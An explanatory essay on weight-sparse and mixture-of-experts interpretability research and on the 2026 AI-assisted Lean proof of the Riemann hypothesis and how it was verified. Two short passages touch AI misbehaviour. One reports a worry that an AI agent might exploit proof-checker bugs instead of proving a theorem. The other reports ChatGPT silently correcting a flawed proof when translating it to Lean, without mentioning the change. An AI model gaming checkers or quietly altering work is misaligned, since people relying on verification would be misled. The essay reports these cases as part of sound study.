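Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same prediction error on ordinary code. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run.

Much of the waste comes from hardware. Graphics chips multiply large, solid blocks of numbers and can't skip the zeros scattered through them. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits for multiplying solid blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues don't expect models of this kind ever to be as efficient as dense ones or as capable as the best models.

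For a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better. Spreading a million connections across 100,000 neurons instead of 10,000 reduces the average from 100 per neuron to 10 and allows more possible arrangements. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made circuits larger. Gao and colleagues couldn't keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this as a challenge.

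Since the best models will probably stay dense, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate one model's activations into the other's before every attention and MLP block. A run that starts in one model and finishes in the other should still give the dense model's predictions.

In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make it end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. These edits show that the bridge can find a direction the dense model uses, but not that the dense model computes the signal in the same steps as the sparse model.

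### Do the small circuits match the model?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on short English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two pronoun tasks, though the advantage was less consistent on a task about question marks. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which a sentence about a man should continue with "is" and one about a woman with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The nonsense task was harder than the real pronoun task, which took about 10 nodes, but the search can evidently build a circuit for something the model doesn't do.

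It can also find the wrong method for a real task. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, where choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name works equally well. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero. Those circuits used the shortcut, while the model must have used a different method.

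Part of the problem is a step in transformers that rescales activations to a standard size. When most nodes are off, this step magnifies the few that remain, so weak contributions can look sufficient. Preventing the rescaling made the circuits much larger. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero, which usually gives smaller circuits than setting them to their average values, as Gao and colleagues did. Drori later suggested that averages might have been more faithful. The fault is in the search rather than in sparse training, and it resembles the one Bushnaq and colleagues found in their six-piece circuit for "her". But nobody has yet shown that the 16-fold difference would remain under a stricter search.

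### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights instead of circuits. They removed a single weight, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

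To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied. For the rule to pass, this had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight only where the rule didn't apply could undo no more than 25%. The rule also couldn't apply to more than half of the text, since a rule that is always true would explain nothing. For the "import" weight, the two figures were 100% and 0%.

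The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only those that passed reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliably, on ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

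The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because they have the same architecture and learned from the same stories. The dense controls also show why the rules need to be checked on new text, since 12% of Pythia's weights seemed explicable until the researchers did this. The percentages varied by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

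Most of the sparse models' nonzero weights still failed. Some may have failed because the rules describe only nearby words and can't easily express something like "inside an unfinished string". A passing rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it contributes to the calculation. Someone could use it to predict which text an edit to that weight would affect, but would need more information to predict how.

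### Cheaper ways to impose sparsity

Removing weights after training takes far less compute than training a sparse model, but it may not have the same benefit. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from an image classifier and retrained it to recover accuracy. A measure of the wiring's modularity rose from 0.27 to 0.54 with 70% removed and to 1.03 with 90% removed. Zhang then looked for the circuit behind each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator", while limiting the rescaling that had made the results of Drori's search misleading.

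The pruned models' circuits contained 3 to 9 times fewer weights than the original model's, but only because the pruned models had fewer weights throughout. They used a slightly larger share of the nodes, 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more than the original's 15.0%. They also overlapped as much as the original model's circuits did, so modular wiring didn't guarantee separate functions, as in the evolution experiments.

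This raises the question of whether OpenAI's result depends on how circuit size was measured. Gao and colleagues counted connections, and a sparse model has fewer of those by design. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on the pronoun tasks, which suggests that the measure doesn't fully explain the difference. A model that is sparse through much of its training may develop a different organisation from one whose weights are pruned afterwards. But Zhang's model also handled images and was much less sparse, so the experiments don't isolate the cause.

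Other constraints seem to reduce ability less. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that limits how many tokens attend to one another. The resulting circuits needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to about 100 times fewer connections, with performance maintained. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons can be active in each MLP block, and reports that a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme sparsity. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrite a dense model's weights as sparse factors without changing the original training.

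### How a mixture of experts works

The most widely used form of sparsity had nothing to do with readability. In a mixture of experts, many smaller networks replace each large MLP block, and a router chooses a few of them for every token. Suppose the router gives four experts scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, and uses the best two. It converts their scores into weights that add up to 1:

output = 0.73 × expert 1 + 0.27 × expert 2

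The model does not run the other two experts on that token. Unlike scattered zeros, an unused expert is a contiguous block of weights that the chip can skip, so this kind of sparsity saves computation. Developers of large models adopted it mainly for that reason.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, used toy models to test whether a mixture of experts also reduces superposition. Their networks compressed a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructed it. For 100 features, a dense network had 20 dimensions, while the mixtures divided the same 20 among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Features in different experts can't interfere with each other. The dense network packed the most features into each dimension, and the number fell towards one as the number of experts increased.

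The dense network also reconstructed its input more accurately, because superposition let it store more. The difference in error was roughly 0.03 to 0.08, and it narrowed as the number of experts grew. In these experiments the clearer representation usually came with slightly higher error, although Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that mixtures could be easier to interpret without losing performance. Less superposition doesn't guarantee readable neurons, since separate features can still lie along directions that don't line up with individual neurons.

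### Neurons and experts in real models

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) studied neurons in 12 language models. They tested how well a simple classifier could recognise each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and pieces of code, using 1 to 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough, the concept isn't spread across many. Classifiers using a single neuron from an expert often worked almost perfectly, while those using one from a dense model did much worse.

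Size alone does not explain the advantage. OLMoE, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all of its parameters for each token. Models that used a smaller share of their experts also tended to have clearer neurons, though those models differ in other ways.

The method may exaggerate the difference, because Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. If 90% of those tokens were examples of the concept, a classifier that labelled every token as an example would have an F₁ score of about 0.95. They also reported the best expert in the best layer for each concept, which gives a mixture many more chances to score well. The results are good evidence that the router and a neuron together can pick out a concept, but weaker evidence that the neuron can do so alone.

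Herbst and colleagues then tried to describe whole experts. For each expert, a language model read the 20 texts on which the expert most changed its own model's activations, and wrote a one-sentence description. Another language model used the description to tell texts that activated the expert from texts that activated other experts, and its F₁ score was above 0.8 for most experts. The tasks described included completing chemical names, continuing patent documents and closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics.

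They tested 30 of OLMoE's experts with 600 new sentences. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", an expert for such phrases should be active at the second "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor to the expected word or among the top eight in its layer. But OLMoE uses 8 of the 64 experts in each layer for each token, so almost any expert the router chose could reach the top eight. A more informative result is that the router did not choose the expert in 80% of the sentences written for other experts.

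### Subroutine or token filter?

Herbst and colleagues describe experts as sub-routines for specific tasks. Other researchers have argued that routers respond mostly to the token itself, in which case an expert might only raise the scores of words that often follow that token. The new sentences can't show which view is right, because sentences written for different experts differed in both wording and task.

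One way to distinguish a token filter from a subroutine is to keep the words the same and change the task. "We need to address the elephant in the" calls for a stock phrase, while "The keeper fed the elephant in the" doesn't. A token filter would be active in both, and a subroutine for completing stock phrases only in the first. The reverse test keeps the task and changes the words. If an expert closes brackets in general, the router should select it in Python and ordinary prose as well as in LaTeX. An expert that works only in LaTeX may still perform a real operation, but the model would need separate copies of that operation for other contexts, as in the networks that learned addition twice.

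Researchers would also have to disable experts and look for a double dissociation between closing brackets and other tasks that involve the same tokens. Herbst and colleagues measured how much each expert contributed to a word's score, which doesn't show whether the model could do the task without that expert.

Finally, a subroutine's output should change correctly with its input. The expert should favour one closing bracket after one open bracket, and two after two. A filter that had learned only the most common continuation would favour the same one each time. Researchers could force the router to send the expert unfamiliar text and check whether it still favoured the right number of closing brackets.

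Herbst and colleagues' measure of specialisation doesn't answer the question either. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and compared the words each expert promotes with the average for its layer. In late layers, experts looked far more specialised with 5,000 groups than with 10, which the researchers interpret as evidence that experts specialise in precise tasks rather than broad subjects. But finer groups generally reveal larger differences. For example, an expert that favours one kind of bracket over another looks ordinary when all punctuation is in one group. A filter that promotes a few particular words would also score highly with 5,000 groups.

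## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Researchers have to experiment on an expert or an attention head to find out what it does, whereas every lemma in a formal proof states exactly what it establishes. On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had found it with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic, and he published it only as Lean code. Anyone can inspect every step, but when the proof appeared nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument.

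Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number s and returns another. When the real part of s is greater than 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros. According to the hypothesis, all the other zeros have real part ½. If the hypothesis is true, it tightly limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

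In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the code found 175,187 files with about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, an average of about 100 lines and five theorems or lemmas per file. Maier says the code had no comments, but in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, Jay (2026) reports that one file has some.

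Alpöge's announcement also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and news reports repeated the figure. He later said it was a joke he had expected mathematicians to recognise, as 自由時報 reported in *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026). According to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026), he also admitted that the code was full of junk but pointed out that it compiled.

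### What the Lean community checked

Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof met all four criteria (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

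The first is that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it. Alpöge used the definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which Sutherland (2026) reproduces in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In words, it is:

```
for every complex number s:
    if   zeta(s) = 0
    and  s is not −2, −4, −6, ...
    and  s is not 1
    then the real part of s is 1/2
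```

People wrote this definition well before the proof, in the project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. Specialists could therefore check what the theorem means by reading a few lines and the definitions behind them, without opening Alpöge's files.

The second criterion is that the code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. The third is that the code proves the right statement. Otherwise, someone could redefine the zeta function to have no zeros, which would make the theorem trivial. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

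The last criterion is that the proof itself is valid. Lean's kernel checked every step, and so did several other checkers that programmers had written independently in different languages. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that this precaution had become more important during 2026, because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in such checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has never seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to, but he wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. In Sutherland's test, con-leche checked about 1.47 million declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, using 64 processor threads. (This is more than the number of theorems and lemmas because Lean generates extra declarations automatically.)

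### What a reader needs that the kernel doesn't

A Lean lemma has a statement and a proof. Once the kernel has checked the proof, later lemmas can rely on the statement alone, just as a caller can use `square` without reading its body. In this sense the whole proof is modular. But a lemma that is easy for the kernel to check may do little to help a person understand the argument.

Suppose someone wants to prove that a² + b² + c² is at least ab + bc + ca. They could write the supporting lemmas in two ways:

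```
aux_1:  (a − b)² ≥ 0        square_nonneg:  x² ≥ 0 for every x
aux_2:  (b − c)² ≥ 0
aux_3:  (c − a)² ≥ 0        (apply to a − b, b − c and c − a)
```

In both versions, adding the three inequalities and halving the total gives the result, and the kernel accepts either. The first version has uninformative names and states the same fact three times, while the second gives the reader a single fact to check. Neither version explains the reason for choosing these three squares, which is that they add up to twice the difference between the two sides of the inequality. A comment could point this out, but the kernel would ignore it.

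These problems become severe with 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Reading each one for a minute, eight hours every day, would take more than four and a half years, and the reader might still not know which ones mattered.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often each lemma is used, so it is hard to tell how closely the proof resembles the first version of the example. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the files, comes closest to such a count. It shows that every file except the last is imported by at least one other, and that the longest chain of imports passes through 203 files. But importing a file only makes its lemmas available, and some may never be used.

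A community project called rh-trim looked for unused code. Jay reports that removing it would shorten the proof by at most about 8%, and that the trimmed version never compiled. Most of the code evidently contributes to the final theorems, but this test doesn't distinguish a lemma used once, like nearly all of those in LEGO-Prover's store, from one used a thousand times. The project also found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, including established theories that Mathlib lacked. Other proofs could reuse those theories if people can find them among the files.

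### The argument in outline

People can already follow the top level of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas, divides the proof into 14 components and summarises it in three steps.

The first step gives an upper bound on a certain sum over the primes. The bound grows only slightly faster than √x and holds for every x from Y to Y^(3/2), such as from 10,000 to 1,000,000, for arbitrarily large values of Y.

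The second step shows that a zero with real part above ½ would make the sum exceed this limit. A zero with real part 0.6, for example, would make the sum swing by amounts that grow like x^0.6. At x = 10²⁰, x^0.6 is 10¹² while √x is 10¹⁰, and the gap widens as x grows.

The third step uses a symmetry of the zeta function. Any non-trivial zero to the left of the line with real part ½ would have a mirror image to the right. Since there are none on the right, there are none on the left either.

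The last two steps can stand alone, because the atlas includes versions that assume the limit on the sum, and the kernel accepted these separately. A reader can therefore study how the hypothesis follows from the limit without understanding how Alpöge and Claude established the limit. Modules are supposed to help people in this way, but someone had to find the right places to divide the proof.

Most of the difficulty is in the first step. Maier explains that this step comes from Stepanov's method, which relies on polynomials that vanish repeatedly at the same point, as (x − 2)³ does at 2. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repeated vanishing with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum up to x, the chain has about √x lifts, or roughly 1,000 when x is a million.

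*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide that Rubinstein wrote with three AI systems. It reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses stated in classical terms but does not prove any of them outright. Two days after the announcement, a reader could therefore trace the problem back to these 13 hypotheses but still had to rely on Lean for their proofs.

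### A proof less than a hundredth as long

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a complete rewrite in two editions on 25 November. Jay puts the compact edition at about 76,000 lines of code, or 113,000 with comments and blank lines. Counting all lines in both proofs, the compact edition is about 154 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein checked that it proves the same five theorems, which cover the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to a related family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Six kernels accepted the proof.

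The compact edition also compiles in one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer that already has Mathlib, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine.

Removing unused code would have saved at most 8%, so nearly all of the reduction came from better ways to do the same work. Some of it may have come from replacing many special lemmas with a few general ones, and some from shorter arguments or terser code. DreamCoder relies on similar compression to find functions worth keeping.

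Sernau and colleagues recommend reading a longer edition of the proof, which has about 300,000 lines of code, four times as many as the shortest one, along with documentation and a guide. Shortening a proof can remove repetition that obscures its structure, but it can also remove intermediate steps and explanations that people need.

Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. The estimate has no sound basis because it relies on a figure of 250,000 pages for the original.

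### Starting from a written plan

When people formalise a theorem, they usually understand the proof first. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes how a group led by Alex Kontorovich formalised the prime number theorem, which gives the approximate number of primes up to any given number. They began with a blueprint, a map of the statements in the proof and how they depend on one another. Volunteers could choose one statement and prove it in a few spare hours. In 2025, participants in a two-week workshop completed most of what was left, and Kontorovich added the last step.

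The blueprint gave each lemma a purpose before anyone proved it. Participants also wrote lemmas for Mathlib, where later projects could use them. Contributors to a shared library have a reason to state lemmas generally and name them clearly, because strangers will have to find them. Alpöge's files are together about seven times as long as Mathlib, but they served only one project.

Using AI does not explain the difference. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude, working largely alone, formalised that theorem in 11 days. Andrew Wiles had published a 129-page proof in 1995, so mathematicians had an explanation long before they had the code. With the Riemann hypothesis, the code came first, and anyone who now writes a blueprint has to work backwards from it or from Alpöge's brief account of how he and Claude found the argument.

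### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Publishing a written proof alongside the code doesn't guarantee that the two match. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can "blow up". According to Scientific American, this means that they sometimes predict an infinite speed. OpenAI published both a paper and a Lean proof. In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the two differ in several places.

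One lemma in the paper concerns an equation with a given source term. It bounds the solution's derivatives up to order m using the source's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest result in Lean is weaker because it needs the source's derivatives up to order m + 5. The proofs also use different infinite sums. In another case, about the effect of pressure far from the centre of the fluid, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

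Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Their point is that the code doesn't confirm the written argument. They illustrate this with the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

They gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that factorised the left-hand side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, when the correct value is 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the code had compiled might assume that the written proof was right.

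A written proof of this kind is like an unfaithful explanation from a language model, because it doesn't describe the argument that the kernel checked. Someone who learns the proof from the paper is relying on steps that Lean has not confirmed, although an extra derivative may be harmless and the paper's stronger lemma may well be true.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in all written mathematics, as a faithful translation would require, but people can still check particular texts. On the day that Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who claimed to have proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis without AI. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed.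 They also showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis. Masullo's draft had these errors even though it was written for people to read, whereas Alpöge's proof is correct but barely readable.

Torres notes that Alpöge avoided the mismatch by publishing no written proof. But the guides that others are writing could reintroduce it. These include Rubinstein's and a 73-page account that Jimmie Adriazola produced with Claude, which lists the steps it takes on trust. Readers will need some assurance that the guides describe the argument in the code. Links from each step to the matching Lean statement, like those in the atlas, make this easier to check.

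### Certainty and understanding

Shortly after the announcement, Buzzard remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Terence Tao had discussed this situation that summer in a lecture that McBurnett quotes. Tao distinguishes generating a proof from digesting it, which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing it. The last part of digestion is canonicalisation, his term for giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers this the most valuable part, and thinks mathematicians should give less credit for being first. He ranked three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how well people had digested them, and put Alpöge's last.

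The mathematician David Bessis makes a stronger criticism, arguing that mathematics exists to improve human understanding and that AI-written Lean proofs lack abstractions that people can use. He values the intuitions people gain by working out a proof more than the proof itself. His criticism applies well to the original code, which rarely explains what its lemmas are for, but less well to the mathematics. Imitating repeated vanishing with a chain of theta lifts is a new idea that specialists can discuss, even though they would have had trouble finding it by reading the files.

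The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, question whether such a result should count as a proof. They argue that a proof must be intelligible and that mathematicians must be able to share its ideas. They value proofs because a person can, in principle, go through one and see that it is right without trusting anybody. With Alpöge's code, almost everyone has to trust the checkers.

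The kernel's result is easier to confirm independently than this suggests. Sutherland published the exported proof with instructions for checking it, and the fastest check takes under four minutes on a large machine. Mathematicians also routinely rely on published theorems whose proofs they haven't read. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that running a checker gives people a reason to believe the theorem without helping them understand why it holds. They therefore disagree with the Lean community about what should be called a "proof", and the hypothesis is true on either view.

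Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true is useful even without an explanation of why. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, and those that assumed nothing else unproved are now theorems. Volunteers have already combined Alpöge's code with earlier work to prove Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers that is equivalent to the hypothesis. Explaining the proof is also easier to justify now, because nobody risks spending years on an argument that turns out to be wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

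Within ten days, according to McBurnett, a company called Axiom had extended the method to a version of the hypothesis for whole families of number fields, which are enlargements of the ordinary fractions. That result depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet checked in Lean as part of this work. The extension is good evidence that the original proof contains something reusable, though AI systems may have understood what to reuse better than the people working with them.
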